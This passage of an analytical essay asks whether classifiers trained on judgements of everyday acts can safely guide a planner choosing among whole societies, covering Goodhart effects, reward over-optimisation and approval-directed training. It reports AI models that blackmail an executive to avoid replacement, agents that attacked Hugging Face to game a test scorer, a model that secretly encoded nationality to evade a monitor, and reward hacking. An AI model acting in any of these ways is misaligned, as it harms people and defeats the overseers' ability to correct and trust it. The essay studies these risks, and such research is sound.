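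The number of examples matters less than their variety. Everyone at a picnic is conscious, so even a trillion examples of picnics would contain no contrast between conscious and unconscious fun. Someone would have to think of this difference and write cases that specify it. The freedom to object raises a similar problem, since everyone in a story about a lost wallet has it. A learner that starts from a language model already represents both distinctions, which helps Tyre, but it still can't learn from the labels how much either one matters.

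Wentworth doubts that happiness is a single concept. Like Alexander, he points out that different measures of it don't agree very well. If someone doesn't know which of several things she wants, giving her one of them may not satisfy her. Tyre replies that the different kinds of happiness still have more in common than randomly chosen concepts do, and that training on so many examples is like playing a million rounds of twenty questions.

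They disagree mainly about what the AI would then do with the concept. Wentworth expects an AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness from ordinary unlabelled data. He thinks the outcome might be all right if developers could make that concept the target of its planning, but he expects training on ratings to produce a system that aims for good ratings instead. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions during training, and in 990 of them the act that makes people happiest also gets the best rating. In the other ten, the raters mistakenly give the best rating to a different act. A system aiming at happiness would get the best rating 990 times, and one aiming at ratings would get it 1,000 times, so training favours aiming at ratings. Once the system is powerful, it could lock its raters into mechanical suits that press the approval button, or take over the software that stores the ratings.

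Tyre objects that developers would test for this in simulation and penalise it heavily. Wentworth answers that a system with an accurate model of its own training would leave simulated raters alone because the real raters, watching from outside, would mark it down. The same reasoning would lead it to seize the real raters when it got the chance. It would be pursuing the same aim in both situations, so it would not need to plan any deception.

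Tyre also replies that a system has no detailed model of its raters early in training, so it may first learn simpler lessons, such as not hurting people, and keep them. He notes that this requires the system to generalise from "stabbing is bad" and "shooting is bad" to a rule against harming people, but not to the still more general rule of doing whatever earns approval. Wentworth thinks that a truly general AI would work mostly by modelling the world and searching for plans, with little room for fixed urges. Tyre is not convinced, because GPT-4 seems fairly general to him, yet it may be a collection of overlapping rules of thumb.

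Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has questioned the premise that training on a reward makes a system want the reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and that nobody knows how to make a network care about ratings more reliably than about people. His argument leaves Wentworth's prediction uncertain but doesn't support Tyre's.

Wentworth and Tyre also discuss raters who know everything and so make no mistakes. Aiming at happiness and aiming at ratings would then each earn the best rating every time. Wentworth agrees that this would roughly solve the problem of mistaken ratings. Even so, which aim the system acquired would depend on the learner's inductive bias, not on the training data, and the two aims could lead to different actions once the system became able to change the ratings. Tyre then asks about raters who merely know everything the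 AI knows. Wentworth says this might be enough, though it would not reveal harms the AI had never considered, and developers with that much insight could probably set the AI's target directly.

In the original proposal, engineers connect the planner to the classifier themselves, so the system pursues predicted ratings by design. Wentworth's conclusion then follows without any argument about what training produces. His argument is needed for systems that learn their behaviour from a reward model, where nobody explicitly chooses the aim.

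### Concepts that come apart

Stuart Armstrong, a former Oxford researcher who co-founded Aligned AI, accepts that the data leave a choice open and wants the system to detect it. He calls the problem model splintering. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explains that a model splinters when the features used to define a goal stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation means extending the goal sensibly to situations where this happens.

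*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman, Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example. Doctors could once define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always came with it. Surgeons then learned to stop a patient's heart and start it again, so we moved to a definition based on the brain. A police robot still using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. If doctors ever learn to rebuild brains, we will have to revise the definition again. According to Franklin and colleagues, nearly all human concepts are collections of correlated features like this, and only mathematical ones are safe from splintering when the correlations fail.

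A learner may pick the wrong feature, as the network in the tank story did when it learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. A classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs was actually detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right.

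Armstrong's toy example resembles the proposal. An AI learns from pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". It then becomes able to change the words. Its reward could now depend on the faces or on the words, and the original labels are consistent with both. A benchmark from Armstrong and his colleagues requires the AI to detect this ambiguity and produce several candidate rewards.

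The AI can detect the split from unlabelled data. Armstrong describes images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, where both are 0 or both are 1. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but a computer could use hundreds, because even the left curve of either zero would be enough to tell the two kinds of image apart. Unlabelled images of a 0 above a 1 show that the upper and lower digits can differ. In the same way, an unlabelled description of a safe society without freedom shows that safety and freedom do not always occur together. A system that predicts the results of its own plans would produce many such descriptions.

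The obvious next step is for the system to ask a person. A simple version would work like this:

1. Train several functions that all fit the labels but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled cases.
2. Score each new case with all of them.
3. If the scores are close, use them. If they differ by more than some threshold, ask people to judge the case, and discard the functions that the answer contradicts.

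The two earlier formulas weight safety and freedom in opposite ways, but they give similar scores, 5.9 and 5.1, to a society with 6 for safety and 5 for freedom. Their scores for the world government differ widely, so the system needs to request a human judgement in that case but not for the first society.

Some experiments support the method. In 2022, Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn trained several classifiers to agree on labelled data and disagree on unlabelled data, then used a few extra labels to choose between them. This worked better than earlier methods when two features were perfectly correlated in training. Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2023 that an agent based on concept extrapolation could solve the CoinRun problem without new information about rewards. In all these tasks, though, a person can immediately see which features no longer occur together and which of them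 matters.

If the system asks people about world states, their answers will be unstable, as they were in the kidney and experience machine studies. But it would ask far fewer questions, perhaps few enough for a group like Fishkin's to spend a weekend on each. This seems a better use of careful deliberation than labelling randomly chosen societies. A more serious limitation is that the system asks only when the functions disagree. If they all leave out the freedom to object, they may all give the world government a high score, and the system won't ask anyone about it.

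People may also have no settled answer to give. Armstrong points out that the old idea of temperature developed into two concepts, one in physics and one in the study of how warm we feel, and that neither is wrong. He doesn't believe human values have a true essence that a good enough method would find, and he concludes that theory can't guarantee either success or failure in extrapolating them. As an encouraging example, he traces a fairly straight line from the claim that all men are created equal to votes for women. But the line looks straight to people who already accept that women should vote, and many of those who signed the original claim would have extended it differently.

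Armstrong is more hopeful than Wentworth about systems that pursue their own reward signal. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the hypothesis that best fits its training data is that it should produce such videos. He thinks the next-best hypothesis would be that it should produce actual happy people, because a good model of the world includes the people who caused the videos, and this hypothesis is much simpler than one involving share prices or the moons of Jupiter. Developers might then only have to rule out the first hypothesis. He calls this a strong belief that he has not proved.

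### Reward models on unfamiliar tasks

Engineers can measure how reward models generalise, at least on tasks that people can check. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, across 69 such pairs. Each model had to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better, so random guessing would score 50%. The researchers also estimated the accuracy each model could reach if trained on the test task itself, then divided its actual accuracy by that figure to get a measure they called elicitation.

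Training on one task sometimes carried over well to another. LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta with about 30 billion parameters, was trained to judge Python programs and then judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy. That was 87% of the accuracy it could have reached with training on history. The same ratio was 75% when models trained on easy visual puzzles were tested on much harder ones, and 96% when models trained on normal Python were tested on a version with altered rules. These results suggest that the models had learned something as general as "follow the instruction".

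Clymer and colleagues then wrote cases in which following the instruction conflicted with other features of a good answer. In a simplified example, the user asks for the name of an animal that barks, written without capital letters, but mentions that a reply in capitals would earn $100. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the reply in capitals. They also preferred correct answers when the user had asked for wrong ones, and favoured common human misconceptions. Larger models did better on tasks that were only unfamiliar, but on average they did no better on these cases.

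The trained models tended to make the same mistakes as a much simpler rule, which picks the response to which the original language model assigns a higher probability. This was the researchers' best clue to how the models generalised. LLaMA-30B agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples and with the correct answer on only 66%. It may have learned to prefer the sort of helpful, agreeable character common in internet text, though the researchers found only weak evidence for this.

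Accuracy on familiar tasks was also a poor guide to which training method generalised best. On 15 of the hardest tests, the standard method was 94% accurate when trained and tested on the same kind of task. On unfamiliar tasks, it beat the simple probability rule by only 4 points out of a possible 48 or so on the researchers' adjusted scale. Another method, which looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good responses from bad ones, was only 86% accurate on familiar tasks but beat the rule by 12 points on unfamiliar ones. It still performed close to or worse than guessing on six of the 15 tests.

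Generalising from easy puzzles to hard ones is probably the closest match to generalising from acts to world states, but hard puzzles follow the same rules as easy ones, while judging a society can raise questions that don't come up in judging what someone does with a wallet. The models in the study are also old, and current ones would surely do better on many of the tests. The method is still useful because it shows why a classifier should be tested on cases designed to separate features that usually occur together. A classifier trained on acts might correctly rate prosperity above famine only because it gives higher scores to pleasant-sounding descriptions, and it would then also give a high score to a world government that was described pleasantly.

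### Narrow training that changes broad judgements

Training on small cases can affect a model's answers about large ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, while the original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the share was about 6%. The fine-tuned model sometimes produced the claim that AI should enslave humans, and some of its answers about what it would do as ruler of the world involved killing opponents. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

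They also ran a version in which the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the model's answers to other questions hardly changed, so the flaws alone did not cause the shift. In the original version, the model apparently learned something about the character of an assistant who would secretly give people dangerous code, and applied it to other questions.

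In an extended version of the work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, some models gave misaligned answers as often as half the time. Other researchers produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. In 2026, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues proposed that this happens because a general change towards harmful behaviour fits the training examples more efficiently than a change limited to one subject. They needed an extra penalty to make a model give bad advice only about medicine. In a related experiment from late 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned a model on old names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were the 19th century, mentioning the telegraph as a recent invention.

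Training on good verdicts about wallets might make a model kind to humanity, just as training on bad code can make it hostile. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's normal behaviour, so the effect seems to work in both directions. The labels can affect other judgements this way only because the model has already learned from text to associate certain acts with certain kinds of people. But kind people disagree about how much freedom to give up for peace, so learning to answer like a kind person doesn't settle how a model should judge the world government.

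### What language models prefer among outcomes

If a language model supplies most of the large-scale judgement, its judgement before training on labels matters. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and prompted 23 models to choose the preferred outcome from a pair by answering "A" or "B". They repeated each question 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

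They then fitted a score to each outcome by a method much like the one used for disability weights. Each outcome o has an average utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o), and

P(x preferred to y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. There are 124,750 possible pairs, but about 9,000 well-chosen comparisons are enough to fit the scores. If the scores also predict choices between pairs that the researchers held back, the model's preferences are coherent.

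The scores predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-back choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Larger models were more coherent, and the largest almost never preferred x to y and y to z but z to x. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues could read the scores from the internal activity of large models, but hardly at all from that of small ones.

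Some models had disturbing preferences, which ranked the model's own existence above the well-being of some people or were hostile to specific individuals. The researchers then trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in scenarios outside the training set. This is direct evidence that training on labels for some outcomes can improve judgements of others, although the training and test scenarios were both about outcomes, not everyday acts.

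Critics of the study have focused on its forced-choice format. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that GPT-4o usually answered that it valued people from different countries equally when they allowed that response. A small preference, or a habit that appears only when a model must pick a letter, can look like a firm ranking if it is consistent enough. It is also unclear how well these answers predict a model's actions.

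Coherence is also not evidence that a ranking is right, because people who put safety first and people who put freedom first can both be coherent. Most of the 500 outcomes are single events, and some concern only the model, such as receiving a coffee mug, so a model can rank them all consistently without having a stable view of a whole society.

### Whether a language model already provides the function

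In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that this kind of model had made it much easier to specify a function that distinguishes valuable outcomes from worthless ones, a part of the alignment problem that had worried earlier writers, including people at MIRI. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant, not just what they literally said. Barnett predicted that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He claimed that developers could get an explicit value function out of GPT-4, not that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes. Having such a function is more useful than knowing that an AI understands values but might lie about them or withhold them.

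Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting the right values into its preferences, and he compared the help accurate predictions gave with this to the help smooth ball bearings would give someone building a perpetual motion machine. The complexity of human values mattered because it gave developers more to get into those preferences. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, similarly recalled that people had expected an AI to work out human values by reading about them, and that the hard part was making it care. He accepted that one older argument, that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI, didn't apply to language models.

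Rob Bensinger argued that it should be harder to make an AI care about human values than to make it understand them. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry or economics will make wrong predictions, and correcting those beliefs will tend to improve its reasoning in general. Wrong goals don't get corrected in this way, because an AI that wants something else can behave well in training if it expects this to serve its real goal later. He added that an AI with half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the other half.

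Barnett's defenders answered that training can supply the missing pressure. If half the training examples reward good behaviour, a model will be corrected for behaving badly just as it is for getting facts wrong. For instance, a model that learns never to lie will be corrected when it refuses to lie to a murderer, and will gradually learn the exceptions. This argument is convincing for behaviour that the developers can see and judge, but it doesn't help with a system that behaves well for the wrong reason, or with outcomes that nobody knows how to label.

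Critics in the same discussion also asked what anyone gained from a function that judges what is good only as well as an ordinary person, since programmers could always have written a short instruction to phone a stranger and ask. Another participant replied that the comparison was unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can use the system's own information about its planned action.

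Barnett's narrow claim has held up well for everyday cases. Recent models are far more consistent than Delphi was, and developers already use models to supply feedback that once came only from people. However, "about as well as people" is a low standard for judging world states, because people's own answers vary so much with the wording of the question. The experiments on insecure code also show that training on a few thousand examples from an unrelated subject can change the function's answers, so developers would at least have to freeze the model before relying on it.

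A 2025 experiment also supports the distinction between knowing what is right and caring about it. Researchers at Anthropic put 16 language models from various developers in a fictional company that was about to replace them or change its goals. Many of the models tried to blackmail an executive in at least some runs, and some did so even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was unethical.

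An AI may not need to share our view of world states to be safe. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of the safety we get from an AI's motives will come from motives about its own acts, such as a refusal to take any opportunity to seize control. These motives need not closely resemble human ones, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation the AI actually meets. Labels on acts suit this goal much better than they suit the proposal to judge world states. But the relevant acts would be deceiving supervisors or disabling controls, and few of the existing datasets about drums and wallets contain anything like them.

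### The experiment that would test the proposal

None of these studies trains a classifier only on everyday acts and then tests it on whole societies, and possibly no published experiment does. Clymer and colleagues used the closest method, and Mazeika and colleagues studied the closest subject. The experiment would take fairly little compute compared with training a new model.

The researchers would first collect comparisons of everyday acts and remove any about governments, wars or populations. They would fine-tune a language model on the rest, then ask it to choose between pairs of societies described in text. Raters would judge the same pairs several times, with the wording changed each time, to show how accurately any classifier could predict their answers. If raters give their usual answer 86% of the time, as they did on the hard kidney cases, even a classifier that always predicts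 the usual answer will match their answers only 86% of the time.

The main complication is that the language model may already agree with raters before fine-tuning. Suppose the fine-tuned model agrees with raters on 78% of pairs, the same model without fine-tuning agrees on 74%, and a version trained directly on societies agrees on 90%. By the measures from the 2023 study, elicitation would be 78/90, or 87%, but the improvement due to the labels would be (78 − 74)/90, or about 4%. The researchers would also need a version trained on irrelevant comparisons, such as which of two recipes is better, since any training on comparisons might help a little.

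A more revealing test would use two groups of raters who agree about acts but not about societies. One group might put safety first and the other freedom. Researchers would train a separate classifier on each group's judgements of acts, then check whether each classifier predicts its own group's judgements of societies better than the other group's. If so, the judgements of acts contain some information about the raters' social values that people can't easily see in them. If both classifiers give the same answers about societies, those answers come from the language model, not the raters' own views.

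The test pairs should include many in which one good is present without another, such as a safe society without freedom, or a happy one that depends on a lie. An average over all pairs would hide failures on these, just as Delphi's overall accuracy hid its answer about genocide. The researchers could also train several classifiers from different random starting points and check whether they disagree on the pairs they get wrong. A system could use such disagreement as a signal to ask for help, but it would have no warning if the classifiers confidently made the same mistakes.

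## What happens when a system searches for high-scoring outcomes

A classifier could do almost perfectly on a test of that kind and still be a bad guide for a planner. Suppose that out of every 10 million worlds a system could bring about, one is excellent and ten are bad but get the same score as the excellent one. The classifier scores all the rest correctly. Researchers who checked 10,000 randomly chosen worlds would have only a 1% chance of finding a mistake.

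The system then scores 100 million candidate worlds and picks one with the highest score. About 10 of the candidates are excellent, and about 100 are bad worlds that score as excellent. These 110 share the highest score, so the system will pick a bad one about 91% of the time (100/110).

The test measures how often the classifier is wrong about typical worlds, but the result of the search depends on how often it is wrong about the worlds it scores highest. For the highest-scoring world to be excellent 90% of the time, only 1 world in 90 million could be a disguised bad one, which is nine times rarer than the excellent ones. Similarly, if a disease affects one person in 100,000 and screening wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, about 99% of the people it flags are healthy.

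The same classifier does much less harm in a smaller search. The chance that at least one candidate is a disguised bad world is about 0.1% among 1,000 candidates and 63% among a million, so a system that searches only 1,000 will nearly always pick a decent world with a correct score.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual modern version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains several mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

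Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get some good ones, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best. Suppose a world's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and the same spread. A world that scores 10 then has an expected true value of 5. Halving every score would correct the estimates, but the system would still choose the same world because the order wouldn't change. This problem is mild, since higher-scoring worlds still have higher true value on average.

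Extremal Goodhart occurs when a search goes beyond the range in which the score and the goal were correlated. Among ordinary societies, fewer complaints about the government may well indicate a better government, but a society with no complaints has probably banned them. Any correction based on ordinary societies would miss this, and a system that searches for high scores will look for such cases.

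In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth argues that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, because an approximation that is accurate everywhere causes no trouble. If a classifier's score is never more than 0.05 from the true value, for example, the world it ranks first is at most 0.1 worse than the best one available. Tyre objects that when he tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day, he ended up reading lighter books. But page count was probably a reasonable measure for the books he had been reading before, and it failed on the books that his target gave him a new reason to choose. A test on held-back cases doesn't establish that a classifier meets Wentworth's condition, because it estimates the average error rather than the largest error anywhere.

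### When extreme scores come from errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when a search for high scores finds high value. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The result depends on the tails of the distributions of V and X, meaning how quickly large values become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

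Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent, and the system considers only options whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of these options approaches that of an option picked at random. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

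For example, suppose the true value V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. The chance of a true value above 10 is then about 1 in 10²³, while the chance of an error above 10 is 1 in 1,000, so almost every score above 10 comes from an error.

The usual penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't remove this problem. Developers measure that movement by the KL divergence, the sum over all outputs x of P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)], where P(x) is the new model's probability of producing x and Q(x) is the original model's. If the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can behave as before nearly all the time and very occasionally produce an output whose score is far too high. Its average score can be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero and the outputs are no more useful than before.

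Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. The classifier in the proposal can't have heavy-tailed errors, because its scores lie between 0 and 1. But this limit does little to solve the problem, since the bad worlds in the search of 100 million never scored higher than an excellent one.

The encouraging half of the result also requires errors to be independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. They give a counterexample in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options get exactly the right score. The errors average zero at every true value and have light tails. But an exactly scored option can score 10 only if its true value is 10, while an ordinary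 option needs an error of about 10, which has a probability of roughly 1 in 3.5 million. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore ordinary. (The paper gives the limit of their average true value as 0. It appears to be 1, the top of the ordinary range, but the point survives.)

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependence between the true value and the error more generally. When both are normally distributed and the true value varies more, the true value keeps improving as the threshold rises, even if the two are correlated. But the paper also gives a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mainly when the true value is small. In one version, the average true value of all options is 1 and the minimum is 0, but options that score above 20 have an average true value of about 0.0025, so the search does much worse than a random choice.

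Judging societies looks more like the second case. If a world government imprisons its critics, people report fewer problems, so the score rises even though the imprisonment lowers the true value. Errors of this kind are not independent of the true value, because the same fact causes the error and lowers the value.

### Measurements on language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect without collecting human judgements at every stage, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models of various sizes on the gold model's labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model. They optimised using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N, which involves generating N answers with the language model and keeping the one with the highest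 proxy score.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept rising as optimisation increased, while the gold score first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the fall comes from dependence between errors and true value, since light-tailed independent errors would not produce it. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for models that could.

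How much optimisation can a given amount of data support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. According to their theory, the best possible gain is roughly proportional to

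√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. For best-of-N, K is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.0 for 8,192.

With noise-free labels, a curve based on √ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. Returns to data diminish very quickly on this curve, because √ln M rises by only 40% as M grows from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The experiment treats the gold model's judgements as correct by definition, so it leaves out errors that human raters share.

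The theory implies that a planner needs at least 18 million comparisons to get the full benefit of searching 100 million worlds, even if every comparison is relevant to its choice. This estimate assumes that each world's value is unrelated to the others, so a classifier that generalises well could need fewer. Still, 18 million is far more than the few carefully considered labels that deliberating groups could supply.

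The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation across many training methods and model sizes. It also describes reward models that reason in writing before scoring. They do better on validation tests than reward models that answer directly, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train another model on their scores. A developer who picked the classifier with the best test accuracy could therefore pick the worse training target. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The language model trained on its scores exploited this until training collapsed.

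According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a common remedy is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a warning, much as in concept extrapolation. The models may still share an error. For example, the survey notes that reward models learn from people to prefer longer answers.

### How much information a safe score needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what a score on outcomes must contain for a very capable agent to maximise it safely. They argue that the danger comes from competence. A humanoid robot with a random control program will fall over and lie on the floor. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random score will rearrange the world to raise that score, and very few of the possible rearrangements are good for people.

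Their main theorem gives a minimum of (1/p) × D bits of information about the designer's preferences, where p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D measures how hard it is to identify a safe one. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the score has to pick out many safe ones.

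Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, the designer wants a 90% chance of a safe result, and each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. In the simplest version of the theorem, D is about 17.5 bits, so the score needs at least 17.5 billion bits. A label of "good" or "bad" carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 17.5 billion labels, about 10,000 times the number of judgements Delphi had.

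The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This excludes generalisation, which is the reason for training a classifier. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes with the same value. The bound stays just as large if the agent can reach either all or none of the outcomes in each group, but it shrinks if the groups are so broad that the agent can nearly always reach at least one outcome in each. A language model's training text also contains far more than 17.5 billion bits, and some of that information concerns what people value. The theorem therefore explains how strong search could fail, but it doesn't show that a learned classifier must fail.

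They also prove that a little optimisation can help. However little information a designer can convey, some combination of score and optimisation pressure does better than the best uninformed policy, provided such policies differ in value. The theorem doesn't give developers a way to find the right level of pressure.

### Agents that investigate their scorer

A capable agent may also try to find out how its scorer works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the automated scorer and only secondarily to steal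 the answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They took part in the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical.

The incident undermines the assumption that a system will encounter a classifier's errors only by chance. In the search of 100 million worlds, the disguised bad ones turned up at a rate of one in a million. A system that understood the classifier could construct such worlds on purpose, and keeping the search small would then give no protection. The incident is not evidence about how accurately a classifier can judge societies, because the scorer involved graded a hacking test and was not a moral classifier.

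The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and called some of their answers preliminary. Their conclusions about motive also depend partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

### Uses that put less pressure on the classifier

The same classifier may be safe for one job and dangerous for another.

| Use | Accuracy on world states that it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
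| Ranking every reachable outcome | High-scoring errors must be much rarer than excellent worlds | Nothing, if the classifier is that accurate |
| Choosing from a short list | Correct scores for most plans of the listed kind | Plans that nobody would think to list |
| Vetoing catastrophes | Recognition of nearly every catastrophe | Guidance among the plans that pass, and good plans that resemble catastrophes |
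| Approving single acts | None from the classifier, although the approver must foresee consequences | Good strategies that the approver doesn't understand |

Suppose people draft 20 plans and the classifier picks one. If the drafters are no more likely than chance to propose a disguised bad world, the probability that the list contains one is about 0.002%. The probability that it contains an excellent world is 0.0002% at chance, though human drafters would presumably do better. Delphi was used to choose from a short list in this way when it picked among five sentences for a story. A short list no longer protects against disguised bad worlds if an AI compiles it by searching for plans that the classifier scores highly.

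A system can also search widely and then choose at random from the top 1%. Of 100 million worlds, one million would qualify, and about 100 of these would be disguised bad ones, so the risk of choosing a bad one would be 0.01% instead of 91%. However, the system will almost certainly choose a fairly good world rather than an excellent one. A random choice helps only while the threshold is modest, because the results of Kwa and colleagues about heavy-tailed errors apply as the threshold rises.

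A veto can rely on the wider agreement about extreme outcomes. Wentworth notes that errors can matter less among options that both the classifier and people rate very low. For example, a veto that rejects both a plague and a nuclear war doesn't need to rank them correctly. But it might also reject an evacuation before a flood because the description resembles that of a mass deportation.

A veto also gives less protection when the planner can retry. Suppose the veto misses one catastrophic plan in 1,000. If the planner submits a single plan with a 1% chance of being catastrophic, the risk of approving a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. If it revises and resubmits each rejected plan, and the first 1,000 versions are all catastrophic, there is a 63% chance that one gets through, assuming independent misses. A rejection should therefore stop the planner and bring in a person, because automatic retries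 optimize plans to pass the veto.

### Approving acts instead of scoring outcomes

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the act their overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. Such an agent doesn't need a value for every state of the world. The overseer's approval serves as an estimate of the act's advantage, which labels on acts also seem to measure.

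Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up present and future rewards, so an agent can learn to make a strange move now because it leads to more reward later. MONA sets the discount factor γ to 0, so that future rewards don't count, and adds an approval score to each immediate reward. The score reflects how useful an overseer expects the action to be in the long run, and it must not depend on the action's actual results. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to set up later rewards in ways the overseer wouldn't endorse.

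The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that almost any program would pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

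In another setting, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor looked for references to the applicant's nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to secretly encode the nationality in its notes and use it in the decision. In the third setting, an agent in a small grid world could block a camera and then collect a reward twice. MONA prevented the cheating in all three settings, and it often worked even when the approval was noisy. When approval depended on outcomes, cheating over several steps could return.

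These tests are small, since both language-model tasks had only two steps. Under MONA, the agent also still has a reason to fool the overseer with a single action, such as flattering her. MONA also gives up some plans that are better than anyone realises. Experts thought a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a blunder until the game was over, and an overseer who couldn't see its point would not have approved it. Marklund and colleagues similarly argue that scoring outcomes can reward an AI for curing cancer even if nobody knows how to do it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited. They gave that advice 18 months before the Hugging Face attack.

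Approving acts one at a time does not fully avoid the need to judge world states. A world government could end dissent through many decisions that each look harmless, and an overseer who judged each one separately might approve them all. To object in time, she would have to foresee the society they were leading to and decide whether she wanted it.
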